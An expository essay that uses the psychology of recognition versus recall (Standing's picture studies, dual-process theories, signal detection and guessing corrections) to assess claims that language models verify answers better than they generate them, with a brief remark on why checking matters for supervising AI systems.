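# Recognition versus recall in human memory as an analogy for language-model verification

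## Recall, recognition and what it means for a model to verify

Psychologists test memory mainly through recall and recognition. In a recall test, a person has to produce an item that is not in view. In a recognition test, the person sees the item and judges whether it is the right one, or picks it out from several. People usually do better at recognition. Language models often judge a proposed answer more accurately than they produce their own, which looks like a similar difference. Some researchers have used the vocabulary of human memory to describe it. How much the comparison explains depends on what each kind of test requires.

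A question about the capital of France can be open (What is the capital of France?), propose an answer (Is it Paris?) or offer a choice (Is it Lyon, Paris, Marseille or Brussels?). The open question tests cued recall. A cue is any information present at the time of the test that helps a person retrieve a memory, such as the words "capital" and "France" here. Free recall gives the person less help. In the usual experiment, a person studies a list of words and later writes down as many as possible, in any order. The nearest equivalent for capitals would be asking someone to name all the capitals they can think of.

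"Is it Paris?" has the form of yes/no recognition, and choosing among four cities has that of forced-choice recognition. Psychologists call the three wrong cities distractors or lures. The 2014 review *Measuring forgetting* has the same four categories but defines recognition more narrowly, as judging whether one has met an item before, so "Is it Paris?" does not qualify. In a yes/no test, rejecting a correct item is a miss and accepting a wrong one is a false alarm. Someone who always says yes never misses but raises a false alarm on every wrong item. Psychologists call a readiness to say yes or no regardless of the item response bias.

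### How a language model answers

A language model is, mathematically, a probability distribution over text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write a reply, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) warn in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* against overstating the importance of this token-by-token process, since people also speak one word at a time.

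The probabilities come from the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts until the model predicts a large body of text well. The parameters don't contain a sentence about Paris that someone could look up. Models depend heavily on their training data but "do not access that data exactly", according to the introductory guide *Language Models* (2023). Saying that a model stores a fact therefore describes what its parameters enable it to do. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested for storage in this sense. They gave models a Wikipedia passage that broke off just before the answer and asked for the continuation, or they replaced the passage's last sentence with a question. They collected eight responses to each task and counted a fact as stored if more than half of the gradable responses to at least one task were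 right. They also switched off thinking, the intermediate text that many models generate before a final answer, because a model might use it to work out a fact it had never stored. Passing is good evidence that the parameters hold the fact in some form, but the researchers acknowledge that failing is weaker evidence that they do not.

In generation, a model answers a question that has no answer choices. In verification, it judges whether a given answer, called the candidate answer, is correct. The candidate is self-generated if the model checking it also produced it, and supplied if it came from elsewhere, such as a user. Answering multiple-choice questions is the counterpart of forced-choice recognition. Researchers do not always distinguish it from verification. Calderon and colleagues, for example, use "verification" for questions with four options.

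Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, define both abilities as probabilities. Their score for generation is the probability that the model gives the correct answer, averaged over a set of facts. For verification they also need to know how often the candidate is wrong. If α is the share of wrong candidates, the score is

(1 − α) × P(accepts a correct candidate) + α × P(rejects a wrong candidate).

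With α at one half, this is balanced accuracy, the average of the rate of accepting correct items and the rate of rejecting wrong ones. A model that always says yes then scores 50%. If only one candidate in ten is wrong, the same model scores 90%, so Davidson and colleagues subtract the score of always saying yes or always saying no, whichever is higher. The score also depends on which wrong candidates are used. Davidson and colleagues point out that a model will reject "Banana" as the capital of France far more readily than "London". The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model verifies and how well it generates, and its size depends on all these choices.

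### The analogy as an argument

Written out in steps, the reasoning from human memory to language models runs like this:

1. People recognize more than they recall.
2. They do so because a shown item removes the need to search memory for it.
3. A model that verifies an answer likewise has no search to make.
4. So models should verify better than they generate.

The human findings in steps 1 and 2, if right, are a precedent for improving a memory system's performance by sparing it a search. The argument depends mostly on step 3, the claim that models perform a search that can be avoided. It also relies on the unstated assumption that judging a candidate is not difficult enough to cancel the benefit of avoiding the search.

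Different evidence bears on each step. Experiments that test people on the same material in both formats show whether they recognize more than they recall, provided the experimenters correct for lucky guesses among a few options. Search is one of several competing explanations in theories of memory. Cases where people recall an item but fail to recognize it would count against it, because someone who can find an item unaided should rarely fail to recognize it when shown it. For models, the obvious test of the conclusion is to ask the same question with and without answer choices. A harder test is to have a model check its own answer, because it has already done any search involved. Problems whose answers have to be worked out show whether the conclusion holds beyond memory.

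It is not obvious what would count as search in a language model. A person trying to remember a name may run through several candidates first. A model computes probabilities for the next token, and it does the same computation whether that token is "Paris" or "Yes". Davidson and colleagues place the difference in the output. Verification typically comes down to a decision between a couple of tokens, such as True and False, while generation draws a whole sequence from the full vocabulary, and the difficulty compounds with each token. This is plausible for long names but much less so for single-token answers. It also doesn't quite fit their own experiments, which prompted the models to write out their reasoning before the final True or False. Their finding that verification develops earlier in training than generation is probably better support for step 3. Calderon and colleagues' finding about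 reverse questions, which ask for a fact in the opposite direction from how the text states it, is probably better support too. They found that models can pick out the answers to many reverse questions that they fail to answer unaided.

Kalai and colleagues arrive at something like the conclusion without any premise about memory. Their idea is that a model which produces only valid statements must implicitly have answered "Is this valid?" about everything it might have produced. To make this exact they set up a yes/no test in which half the items are valid statements from the training text and half are random errors. They then use the model as a classifier: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. With |V| for the number of valid statements, they prove that

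generation error rate ≥ 2 × classification error rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated, and the paper argues that it is small after the first stage of training. If δ is small and erroneous statements far outnumber valid ones, the model's error rate in generation is at least about twice its error rate in classification.

This result is valid, but it supports the analogy less than it seems to. Suppose a model always names a date when asked for birthdays that never appear in its training text. The classifier can only guess, so it is wrong about half the time. The generator is wrong nearly every time, because only one of 365 dates is right for each person. The model has no information about these birthdays, so the large gap in error rates comes entirely from the number of options. The classifier in the proof is also something a researcher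 builds from the model's probabilities. The theorem puts no limit on how inaccurate the model's own reply can be when a user asks "Is this correct?"

Davidson and colleagues state the analogy most directly. They equate generating facts with recall and verifying them with recognition, and they cite psychological theories on which the two depend on related but partly distinct mechanisms. They illustrate the difference with remembering a name versus picking it from a list. Picking from a list is a forced choice, but their experiments gave the models one candidate at a time. They apply the comparison only to facts. They place checking a calculation under the computer science distinction between finding a solution and checking one, and they treat judgments of beauty or literary quality as a separate category.

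Calderon and colleagues are more guarded. They borrow the words "encoding" (for storage in the parameters) and "recall" from psychology expressly as an analogy. They compare facts that a model stores but cannot produce to the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a person is sure of knowing a word but cannot say it. They claim only that there are "functional parallels", not that models have human-like cognitive processes. They suggest that a gap between storing and recalling may arise in any system that stores information under one set of conditions and has to recall it under another. Unlike the explanation in step 2, this one depends on a mismatch between the training text and the question. If it is right, we would expect recognition to suffer too when the question presents the right answer in an unfamiliar context.

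This matters in practice because supervising an AI system consists largely of checking its work. A person or a second model has to judge answers that they might never have produced themselves, which is sound only if judging is easier than producing. Sometimes it clearly is. John D. Cook's blog post *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of factoring. Recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, but confirming a proposed pair takes a split second. Where checking is that easy, an unreliable AI is tolerable. But checking the factors means multiplying them, which gives the same result whoever does it and whatever they remember. A checker that has only its memory to rely on for the capital of France has no such procedure, and it will approve a wrong answer if it learned the same mistake as the system it supervises.

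### What was on the list and what is true

In a laboratory recognition test, the experimenter shows a person a list of words and later asks whether each test word was on it. The right answer depends entirely on the list. Verification means judging whether a statement is true, regardless of where or when anyone came across it. Suppose a person reads a list of sentences that includes "London is the capital of France" but not "Paris is the capital of France". In a recognition test, they should say yes to the London sentence and no to the Paris one, but if they are verifying the sentences, they should do the opposite.

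Psychologists call memory for particular events episodic and general knowledge semantic. Karpicke and Lehman (2013) give the example of a person who studies a list containing the word "tiger" and later fails to remember the word, but still knows that a tiger is a large cat with stripes. Endel Tulving brought the distinction into the experimental study of memory in 1972. He wrote in 1987 that the idea came from hearing conference papers on language understanding, whose speakers were clearly not talking about the kind of memory that psychologists had studied since Hermann Ebbinghaus's work in 1885. Most of the classic evidence on recognition concerns that earlier kind, memory for events. Schacter and Tulving (1982), in *Memory, Amnesia, and the Episodic/Semantic Distinction*, add that the truth of a semantic memory does not depend on any particular context, whereas episodic memory requires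 an awareness of one's own past. They remark in passing that, by this criterion, computers could have semantic memories but not episodic ones.

Brain damage can separate recognizing a right answer from remembering where one learned it. Schacter and Tulving describe E.R., a 34-year-old man who had developed amnesia after a head injury. They asked him obscure multiple-choice questions, such as which of five American presidents holds the world record for shaking hands. When he chose wrongly, they told him the right answer, in this case Theodore Roosevelt. Twenty minutes later he got many of the missed questions right, while on new questions he did no better than chance. Yet he could not say accurately where he had learned the answers, and typically insisted that he had read about them somewhere or that his sister had told him. A single patient proves little about people in general, but the case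 does show that this separation is possible.

General-knowledge tests fall between the word list and the model's task. Like verification, they are about truth, but people answer them from memory, often in a recognition format. *Influence of the DRD2/ANKK1 Taq1A polymorphism on caudate volume in older adults*, a study of a gene variant and brain structure, includes both kinds of test. In the episodic memory test, participants picked out the nouns they recognized from a mix of 16 studied nouns and 16 lures. In the semantic memory test, they chose between two answers to questions such as "What is the capital of Uruguay?"

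*A database of general knowledge question performance in older adults* (Coane and Umanath, 2021) reports the kind of human evidence most relevant to the analogy. Older adults answered 33% of 421 general-knowledge questions correctly in open form. A different group, given four choices per question, answered 59% correctly, though guessing alone would have earned them about 25%. The group without choices did better on 23 of the questions. Choosing among four options also differs from answering "Is it Paris?", because it lets a person compare rival answers. Coane and Umanath observe that open questions typically require a more effortful search of memory, which agrees with step 2 of the argument. They also observe that multiple-choice questions require people to tell the right answer from related wrong ones.

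## Why people usually recognize more than they recall

The older adults who answered Coane and Umanath's questions drew on a lifetime of learning, so nobody can say how well each of them once knew each answer. List experiments give a cleaner comparison because the experimenter controls what people study, for how long, and how soon they are tested, and can test the same material by both recall and recognition.

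The best-known demonstration of how much people can recognize uses photographs. Standing (1973), in *Learning 10,000 Pictures*, showed groups of students anywhere from 20 to 10,000 of them, once each, for five seconds. The largest set took five days, and Standing, who checked the effects of so much viewing, called them "extremely gruelling and unpleasant". The students later saw pairs of photographs, one old and one new, and chose the one that looked more familiar. Those who had seen 10,000 chose correctly in 83% of the pairs. Someone who remembers nothing still gets half the pairs right, so for every wrong guess there should be about one lucky one. Standing therefore counted each error twice:

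number retained = number shown × (1 − 2 × error rate).

The 17% error rate implies that people remembered about 6,600 photographs. Three years earlier, Standing, Conezio and Haber had reported in *Perception and memory for pictures* that people who saw 2,560 photographs chose correctly more than 90% of the time, even with up to three days between study and test.

Neither result includes a recall test, but in a further experiment Standing tested the same people on both recall and recognition. Each group of ten students studied 200 items of one kind and spent 40 minutes writing down everything they could remember. They then took a recognition test of 40 trials, each a choice between an item they had studied and a new one. Students who had studied photographs recalled them by writing short descriptions, such as "Train crossing a trestle".

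| Material (200 items) | Recalled | Retained, by the recognition test | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 51.6 | 175 | 3.4 |
| Words, heard | 37.5 | 142.5 | 3.8 |
| Words, read | 24.5 | 134.5 | 5.5 |
| Nonsense syllables | 11.25 | 48.5 | 4.3 |

The recognition figures are already corrected for guessing. The recognition test always came second, which may have raised the scores a little. Mandler (1980), in *Recognizing*, estimates that recalling a word makes it more familiar for a while. But the students who read words recalled only about 25 of them, so this effect can't account for the other 110 they recognized.

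### A single scale of strength

Perhaps each item leaves a memory trace, and recall needs a stronger trace than recognition does. The 110 words would then be those with traces strong enough for recognition but too weak for recall. In 1980, Mandler already counted this single-strength model among the "more ancient theories" of recognition.

When people study a list that mixes common and rare words, they recall more of the common ones but recognize more of the rare ones. This contradicts the theory that recall and recognition use different thresholds on a single scale of trace strength, which predicts that anything that makes an item easier to recall also makes it easier to recognize. Wherever the thresholds are, the recall result would require the common words to have stronger traces, while the recognition result would require the rare words to have them.

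Response bias does not explain the reversal either. If people were just more willing to say yes to rare words, they would also say yes to more rare words that were not on the list. Mandler cites a 1976 study by Glanzer and Bowles that found more false alarms on common words. People are thus better both at recognizing rare words that were on the list and at rejecting rare words that were not.

A single scale of memory strength could still work if the traces of common words varied more in strength than those of less common words. More common words would then clear the high threshold for recall, and more would also fall short of the low threshold for recognition. But describing a set of words would take two numbers, an average and a spread, and there would no longer be a single answer to how hard an item is to remember. More generally, material that is hard to recall may be easy to recognize,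 and the reverse, so the gap between recall and recognition on one set of items is a poor guide to its size on another.

### Search, then decision

Generate-recognize theory divides recall into two stages, finding candidates and checking them. Walter Kintsch proposed a version in 1970, and John Anderson and Gordon Bower proposed another in 1972, which they restated in *A propositional theory of recognition memory* (1974). In their version, a person trying to recall a list moves through long-term memory from one idea to the next along the associations between them, checking at each idea whether memory connects it to the list. If it does, the person finds the word for the idea and writes it down. In a recognition test, the person sees the word, which brings its meaning to mind, and only has to check whether memory connects that meaning to the list.

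In symbols, if the check is equally reliable however the item comes to mind,

P(recall) = P(search finds the item) × P(check accepts the item)

P(recognition) = P(check accepts the item).

The probability that the search finds a word cannot exceed one, so recall can at best equal recognition, and only if the search finds every word. In Standing's data, the students recalled 24.5 of the words they read. If their check would have accepted 134.5 of those words, their search found about 18% of the acceptable ones.

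The theory also makes the stricter prediction that nobody should recall a word and then fail to recognize it, because the word had to pass the recognition check before the person wrote it down. In *When is recall higher than recognition?*, Tulving (1968) reported such failures for about 10% of words that people had learned to recall perfectly.

Two stages, a search followed by a check, are enough to explain why people recall common words better but recognize rare words better. Common words may be easier to find but harder to check, perhaps because people meet them in so many other places. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the search finds half of the common words and 30% of the rare ones, and that the check accepts 70% of the common words and 85% of the rare ones. Recognition needs only the check, so people recognize more of the rare words (85% against 70%). Recall needs both stages,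 so they recall more of the common ones (35% against about 26%).

A better test changes something that should help only the search. Bower, Clark and colleagues (1969), in *Hierarchical Retrieval Schemes in Recall of Categorized Word Lists*, presented words from nested categories either in random order or as a hierarchy. People can search a hierarchy step by step, for example from animals to birds to particular birds. They recalled two to three times as many words when they saw the hierarchy, and the benefit was smaller in recognition tests. Mandler describes a similar result from Estes and Da Polito (1967), in which people who knew that a memory test was coming recalled more than people who did not, but recognized no more.

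Organization helps recognition less than it helps recall, but it does help, which the theory in its simple form cannot explain. Mandler and two colleagues had people sort unrelated words into categories of their own choosing, then tested their memory at delays of up to five weeks. The number of categories a person had used predicted recall best on an immediate test. It barely predicted immediate recognition, but predicted recognition much better as the weeks went by. Recognition therefore seems to involve something like the search in recall, especially when the memory is old. Later researchers have amended the theory more often than they have abandoned it. McDaniel and Bugg (2008) consider it viable with modifications, and describe a related account in which the relations among items guide the search and details of the individual item support the decision.

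The comparison with language models depends on how people check a candidate as much as on how they search for one. Anderson and Bower give the example of someone who studies the word "dog" in a list while their stomach gurgles and they picture a dog chasing a cat. Later they may remember that "dog" was on the list. If they don't, they may still remember the gurgling, and infer that "dog" was probably on the list because their stomach gurgled throughout it. Their confidence depends on how much such evidence they find. Seeing the item therefore spares a person the search for candidates, but they still have to retrieve evidence that the candidate is right, and sometimes reason from it.

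### Familiarity and recollection

Mandler's own theory starts from an experience that the check does not describe well. You see a man on a bus and are certain that you know him, but you have no idea from where. You try out possibilities (work, television, the milkman) until you remember that he is the butcher from the supermarket. Mandler concludes that people recognize things in two ways. Familiarity is fast and comes without context. Retrieval, which most psychologists now call recollection, is slower and brings back details such as who the man is. The two usually work together in recognition tests. Psychologists call theories of this type dual-process theories.

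If F is the probability that familiarity alone leads a person to say "old", and R the probability that recollection does, then

P(recognition) = F + R − F × R.

The last term prevents double-counting items that people would recognize through both familiarity and recollection. Mandler first proposed that people turn to recollection only if familiarity leaves them undecided, but by 1980 thought it more reasonable that both processes start together and familiarity finishes sooner. This account fits the sorting experiment if familiarity also fades faster than recollection. Soon after studying the words, people can rely on familiarity, so how they organized the words matters little. Five weeks later, they depend more on recollection, which organization helps.

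Mandler tested the equation on pairs of words. People judged whether the second word of a pair had been on the list, and later tried to recall its partner. They recognized 93% of the words whose partners they recalled and 42% of the words whose partners they did not. Without recollection, the equation predicts that recognition depends on familiarity alone, which Mandler estimated at 37% from the same experiment. The 42% result is close to that estimate, but the match is weaker evidence than it seems because both figures come from the same data. A single scale of memory strength could also explain the results if some pairs left stronger traces, which helped with both tasks.

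That reply is the core of the modern single-strength account, on which recollection is just very strong familiarity. Its supporters point out that it is simpler and that researchers struggle to measure the two processes separately. *Computational models can replicate the capacity of human recognition memory* (Androulidakis, Lulham and colleagues, 2008) cites Andrew Yonelinas's 2002 review of a large body of behavioural research as support for two processes. Brain damage gives more direct evidence. Some patients with damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, have poor recollection but normal familiarity. A single scale can explain that, because people whose memory weakened generally would lose their strongest memories first. It has more difficulty explaining the patient N.B., who had poor familiarity but normal recollection after surgeons removed nearby tissue, including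 the perirhinal cortex, and spared the hippocampus. However, N.B. is only one patient, and the finding needs replication.

Mandler explains the effect of word frequency by supposing that people respond to how much a word's familiarity has grown. If one appearance on the list adds an amount d to a word whose familiarity was already b, the familiarity that counts is

d / (d + b).

If d is 1, a common word with a prior familiarity of 9 scores 0.1, and a rare word with a prior familiarity of 1 scores 0.5. If people can retrieve 40% of the common words and 30% of the rare ones, they will recall more common words, but by Mandler's equation they will recognize 46% of the common words and 65% of the rare ones. The account is weak on false alarms, because a word that was not on the list has gained no familiarity and should score zero however common it is. Mandler attributes the extra false alarms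 on common words to their overall familiarity. People would then have to judge listed words by their gain in familiarity and unlisted words by their total familiarity, before knowing which words were on the list.

Checking a fact is more like recognizing a pair of words than a single word, because it means judging whether two things belong together. In Mandler's equations, a pair is familiar to the extent that both of its words are. Two studied words in a new combination would therefore feel as familiar as a pair the person had studied, and the person could tell them apart only by recollection. Likewise, "London" and "capital of France" are both familiar, but that is no reason to think London is the capital of France. Familiarity, the fast process that makes recognition seem effortless, therefore gives little help in verifying a statement unless the whole statement has become familiar as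 a unit.

### Cues and what they match

Both of these theories treat recall and recognition as different operations. In the early 1970s, Tulving and Donald Thomson denied that they are "inherently different". They argued that in either test, a person has a memory trace and some information that might bring it back. According to their encoding specificity principle, a cue helps to the extent that it matches what the person stored at the time of learning. People usually recognize more than they recall because the item itself is usually the closest match. But the principle also allows a cue in a recall test to match the trace better than the item does.

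Godden and Baddeley had divers learn lists of words on land or underwater and then recall them in the same place or the other one. The divers recalled more in the place where they had learned the words, but the place made no difference in a recognition test. One explanation is that seeing the word is such a good cue that the surroundings add little.

A test word can also be a poor match for what a person remembers. Anderson and Bower describe a 1970 experiment by Light and Carter-Sobell, who showed people words such as "jam" after an adjective. People who had studied "strawberry jam" were much less likely to recognize "jam" in "traffic jam", which brought a different meaning of the word to mind. Tulving and Thomson found a similar effect with words whose meanings differ less obviously. People who had studied "black" alongside "train" recognized "black" less well when the test paired it with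 "white".

Anderson and Bower took this as a reason to add a step to their theory. A shown word has to lead to the meaning that the person stored, and sometimes it leads to a different one. In support, they cite Reder, Anderson and Bjork, who found that changing the companion word harmed memory for common words with several senses, such as "black", much more than memory for rare words with one. But if a shown word can lead to the wrong meaning, a person may well recall a word that they would not recognize, so the theory no longer rules out the exceptions that Tulving reported.

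The psychologist James Nairne has argued that a cue works by singling out one memory from its rivals, and that a closer match between cue and memory helps only because it makes this more likely. A cue can match a memory perfectly and be useless because it matches all the others as well. For example, the cue "it was a word" fits every word on a list of 200. A question shown with a possible answer is a richer cue than the question alone, but the added information helps only if it distinguishes the right answer from the wrong ones.

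### Knowing an answer without being able to say it

The most familiar evidence that people store more than they can recall is having a word on the tip of one's tongue. In 1966, Roger Brown and David McNeill induced this state in the laboratory by reading out definitions of uncommon words and asking people for the words. People in this state often knew something about the word, such as its first letter. In Anderson and Bower's theory, their search and check have both succeeded, but they fail at the last step, getting from the meaning to the word. This differs from not finding the idea at all, but a recall score counts the two failures the same, while a recognition test avoids both.

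A related experience is the feeling of knowing, a sense that one would recognize an answer one can't recall. Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, tested its accuracy in two experiments with 22 and 16 people. The method has become standard. People try to answer a question, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. If they can't, they judge whether they would recognize the answer, and a multiple-choice test then shows whether they were right (Nelson, Gerler and Narens, 1984). Hart found the judgments relatively accurate, and other researchers have since found the same with both general knowledge and newly learned lists.

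In *How Do We Know That We Know?* (1993), Asher Koriat argues that the feeling that an answer is in memory comes from the attempt to recall it, rather than from looking into memory and seeing it there. The more information comes to mind, the stronger the feeling, whether the information is right or wrong. The feeling is usually a good guide because what comes to mind is usually right.

This implies that the feeling of knowing should mislead people on questions that bring wrong answers to mind. Koriat (1995), in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, sorted general-knowledge questions by how readily people offered an answer and how often those answers were correct. The feeling was stronger for questions people answered more readily, regardless of how well they later recognized the right answer. How well it predicted recognition varied greatly with how often the answers were correct.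 *The relationship between feelings-of-knowing and partial knowledge for general knowledge questions*, a study of 26 people, similarly found that the feeling predicted recognition only where people had some correct partial knowledge.

Recognition can succeed because it avoids a search, but also because it requires less knowledge than recall. Suppose someone remembers only that the capital of Australia begins with C. They can't recall Canberra from that, but they can pick it out from a list with Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. A better search wouldn't have helped them recall it, because the whole name wasn't in their memory. When people recognize an answer they failed to recall, a recognition score alone doesn't show whether they had the whole answer in memory but couldn't retrieve it, or remembered just enough to reject the alternatives.

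### How much has to be stored

Recalling a memory takes more information than recognizing it, and models of networks of neurons make the difference precise. A network of N neurons, each either on or off and connected to all the others, has about N² connections and stores memories by adjusting their strengths. To recall a memory, the network must restore the state of every neuron, which takes N bits of information. Judging whether something is familiar takes one bit, old or new. If the connections can hold roughly N² bits, the network has room for about N memories to recall or N² to recognize. Androulidakis and colleagues report mathematical results that match this estimate, with capacity growing in proportion to N for recall and N² for familiarity.

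The simplest network that Androulidakis and colleagues tested shows where the advantage comes from. When it stores a pattern, it strengthens the connections between neurons in the same state and weakens those between neurons in opposite states. To test whether a pattern is familiar, one sets the neurons to that pattern and computes the network's energy, which combines how well every connection agrees with the pattern. Lower energy means a closer match, and the average is −N/2 for a stored pattern and zero for a new one, where N is the number of neurons. Other stored patterns add noise, but if they are unrelated, the noise grows only with the square root of their number, so it doesn't hide the difference until the network stores on the order of N² patterns. In recall, each neuron has to reach its correct state using only its own N connections, so noise overwhelms it with far fewer stored patterns.

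*Comparison of Computational Models of Familiarity Discrimination in the Perirhinal Cortex* (Bogacz and Brown, 2003) reports that a network with a related learning rule can judge familiarity with 99% accuracy for up to 0.023 patterns per adjustable connection. A thousand neurons with a thousand inputs each could thus recognize about 23,000 patterns. The estimate for the human perirhinal cortex is about 100 million patterns, with one error in a million. At that capacity, a person who saw a new picture every 30 seconds for a hundred years would still recognize nearly all of them.

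That estimate assumes idealized neurons that are free of noise and respond independently. Real neurons are noisy and their responses are correlated, and in Bogacz and Brown's comparison, correlated inputs sharply reduced the capacity of some networks. With such inputs, a network that weakens the connections between active neurons had up to thousands of times the capacity of one that strengthens them. Bogacz and Brown (2002) also note that recall capacity depends heavily on how sparse the patterns are, meaning how few neurons are active at a time. So the ratio of N² to N is best taken as a result about particular networks, and the human ratio could be very different. Standing's students retained three to five times as many items by recognition as by recall, but they were far from reaching such capacity limits.

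Androulidakis and colleagues simulated Standing's experiment with the same numbers of pictures to check the models against his data. The students in the experiment made more errors after seeing more pictures. In the simplest network, the error rate stayed the same because 10,000 patterns took up so little of its capacity that they hardly interfered with one another. Two other networks came slightly closer to the human results, but none matched them, possibly because the students also relied on recollection, particularly when they had seen only a few pictures.

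According to the capacity argument, recognition is easier than recall because it requires storing less information, regardless of whether recall involves a search. The argument would apply even to a machine that never searches its memory, which makes it attractive for language models. But the networks with these very high capacities only judge familiarity. Bogacz, Brown and Giraud-Carrier (2001) designed one in *Model of Familiarity Discrimination in the Perirhinal Cortex* that cannot recall anything, and they see its efficiency as a reason for the brain to have a separate network for judging familiarity. A language model uses the same parameters to produce answers and to judge them. It may still need less information to accept "Paris" than to produce it, but it does not necessarily have the capacity of a network built only to distinguish old items from new ones.

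## How chance, distractors and bias affect the measured gap

A model with no information about capital cities can still verify answers nearly 50 percentage points more accurately than it generates them, because a yes/no question is much easier to guess. Researchers therefore have to put the two scores on a common scale before they can attribute a gap to memory. There are several ways to do this, and which format scores higher can depend on the method.

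### Correcting for lucky guesses

The usual correction supposes that a person knows a proportion k of the answers and guesses evenly among m choices on the rest. The proportion they get right is then p = k + (1 − k)/m, and solving for k gives

k = (p − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m).

Standing's formula for photographs, which counted each error twice, is the correction for guessing when there are two choices. *Forgetting tracked by recognition of pictures* uses the same formula, under the name "accessibility", to turn 50% correct into zero. In Coane and Umanath's study, older adults answered 59% of four-choice questions correctly, which the correction lowers to 45%. The group without choices answered 33% correctly, so the correction shrinks the difference between the formats from 26 points to 12.

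The verification score that Davidson and colleagues define makes only half of this correction. It subtracts the score a model could get by always giving the same answer, but does not divide by the range left above that baseline. If half the candidates are wrong, a perfect model scores 1 for generation but only 0.5 for verification, and so seems to verify worse than it generates. In their experiments they report plain balanced accuracy, which instead favors verification, because guessing scores about 50% on verification and near zero on generation.

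The correction assumes that a person either knows the answer or has no idea. Someone who remembers only that the capital of Australia begins with C is in neither position, but the formula counts them as knowing the answer if only one option begins with C. False beliefs can make the formula underestimate knowledge. If most people think the capital is Sydney and only 15% choose Canberra, the formula puts the share who know the answer at −13%.

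### Strength and threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1950s to study the perception of faint signals, allows for degrees of knowledge. Each item produces evidence that it is the right one, and the strength of that evidence varies randomly. In the simplest version, the strengths for wrong items follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The strengths for right items follow the same curve, moved up by an amount called d' ("d-prime"). If d' is 0, the person can't tell right items from wrong ones. If it is 3, the two curves barely overlap.

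In a yes/no test, the person says yes when the strength exceeds some threshold. The threshold sets their response bias, and it can move without any change in d'. Suppose d' is 1.5 and the threshold lies halfway between the two averages, at 0.75. The person accepts 77% of right items and rejects 77% of wrong ones. If they lower the threshold to 0, they accept 93% of the right items but also half of the wrong ones, and their balanced accuracy falls to 72%. Their memory is as good as before. One can recover d' from either pair of results with

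d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where the hit rate is the share of right items accepted and z converts a proportion into the corresponding number of standard deviations on the bell curve.

Balanced accuracy doesn't reward a model for always saying yes, but bias can still affect the score. A model that agrees too readily can score poorly at verification even if it consistently gives "yes" a higher probability for right answers than for wrong ones. A researcher with access to those probabilities could make the same model a better verifier by raising the threshold for answering "yes".

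Bias may also partly explain Tulving's finding that people fail to recognize some words they can recall. His 16 students saw a sheet with the 48 words they had learned and 48 they had not, and ticked those they thought they had learned. On average they missed 4.6 of the learned words and ticked fewer than one of the others, which suggests that they were cautious. Treating the averages as if they came from one person gives a d' of about 3.4. With a threshold halfway between the two curves, that person would have missed only about two learned words and ticked about two of the others. Caution can't be the whole explanation, because some failures would remain.

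Generation is also subject to bias, because models differ in how readily they answer when unsure. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests of language models and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". On those nine tests, a model that declines to answer when unsure will score lower than an equally knowledgeable model that always guesses. If the verification test then forces both models to say true or false, the cautious one will show the larger gap.

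### One memory, more alternatives

A forced-choice test needs no threshold, because the person just picks the item with the greatest strength. They are right if the strength of the right item exceeds that of every wrong one. Green and Dai (1991), in *Probability of being correct with 1 of M orthogonal signals*, computed how often this happens. With m alternatives,

P(correct) = ∫ φ(x − d') Φ(x)^(m−1) dx.

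Here x is a possible strength of the right item, and φ(x − d') is the height at x of the bell curve for right items, which shows how likely that strength is. Φ(x) is the probability that one wrong item falls below x. Raising it to the power m − 1 gives the probability that all m − 1 wrong items do, provided their strengths are independent. The integral adds up the product of these two factors over all values of x.

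Green and Dai also give a simple approximation that is accurate to within a quarter of a percentage point. With d' fixed at 1.5, it gives these scores:

| Alternatives | Correct by chance | Correct with d' = 1.5 | After the guessing correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 86% | 71% |
| 4 | 25% | 70% | 60% |
| 16 | 6% | 42% | 38% |
| 100 | 1% | 18% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 5% |

The person's ability to tell a right item from a wrong one is the same in every row. Accuracy falls because more wrong items mean more chances for one of them to seem right by accident. A single wrong item has an average strength of 0, but the strongest of 999 averages about 3.2, more than twice the average for the right item. Correcting for guessing does little to remove this effect, since lucky guesses don't cause the differences between rows. The two-choice score is also higher than the 77% that the same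 person would get in an unbiased yes/no test, because they can compare the right item with a wrong one. Multiple-choice accuracy and verification accuracy are thus on different scales even when neither test involves recall.

Someone who saw only the first and last rows might conclude that this person recognizes well and recalls badly. The calculation simplifies recall, however, by treating it as a choice among 1,000 displayed items. In practice, the person has to think of the possible answers, many will never occur to them, and the ones that do will not be equally tempting. The calculation therefore doesn't settle whether people search their memory, but it does show that a large gap could appear without a search, which makes the gap weaker evidence for one. Even Bower and colleagues' finding that a hierarchy of categories helps recall much more than recognition may have another explanation,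 because a person who knows which category to look in has fewer alternatives to confuse.

Freund, Loftus and Atkinson (1969), in *Applications of Multiprocess Models for Memory to Continuous Recognition Tasks*, came close to testing this idea directly. Ten Stanford students kept track of eight two-digit numbers, each paired with a letter that changed every time the number came up. The test was a yes/no question or a choice among two, four or all 26 letters. For the 26-letter choice, the screen showed only the word "alphabet", which makes that test very nearly cued recall. The students didn't know which test would follow when they studied a pair, so they couldn't prepare for a particular one.

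Accuracy fell as the number of alternatives rose. The researchers compared two mathematical models of this effect. In both, people answer perfectly while a pair is in short-term memory. For older pairs, one model used the guessing correction and the other used d'. The best version of the d' model fitted far better, with a total misfit of 163 against 880. The guessing model predicted scores for two, four and 26 letters that were too close together, so it underestimated how much extra alternatives reduce accuracy. The d' model did worst on the 26-letter test, where its assumption that people consider every letter is doubtful. The students answered that test faster than the four-letter one, so they probably considered only some of the alphabet.

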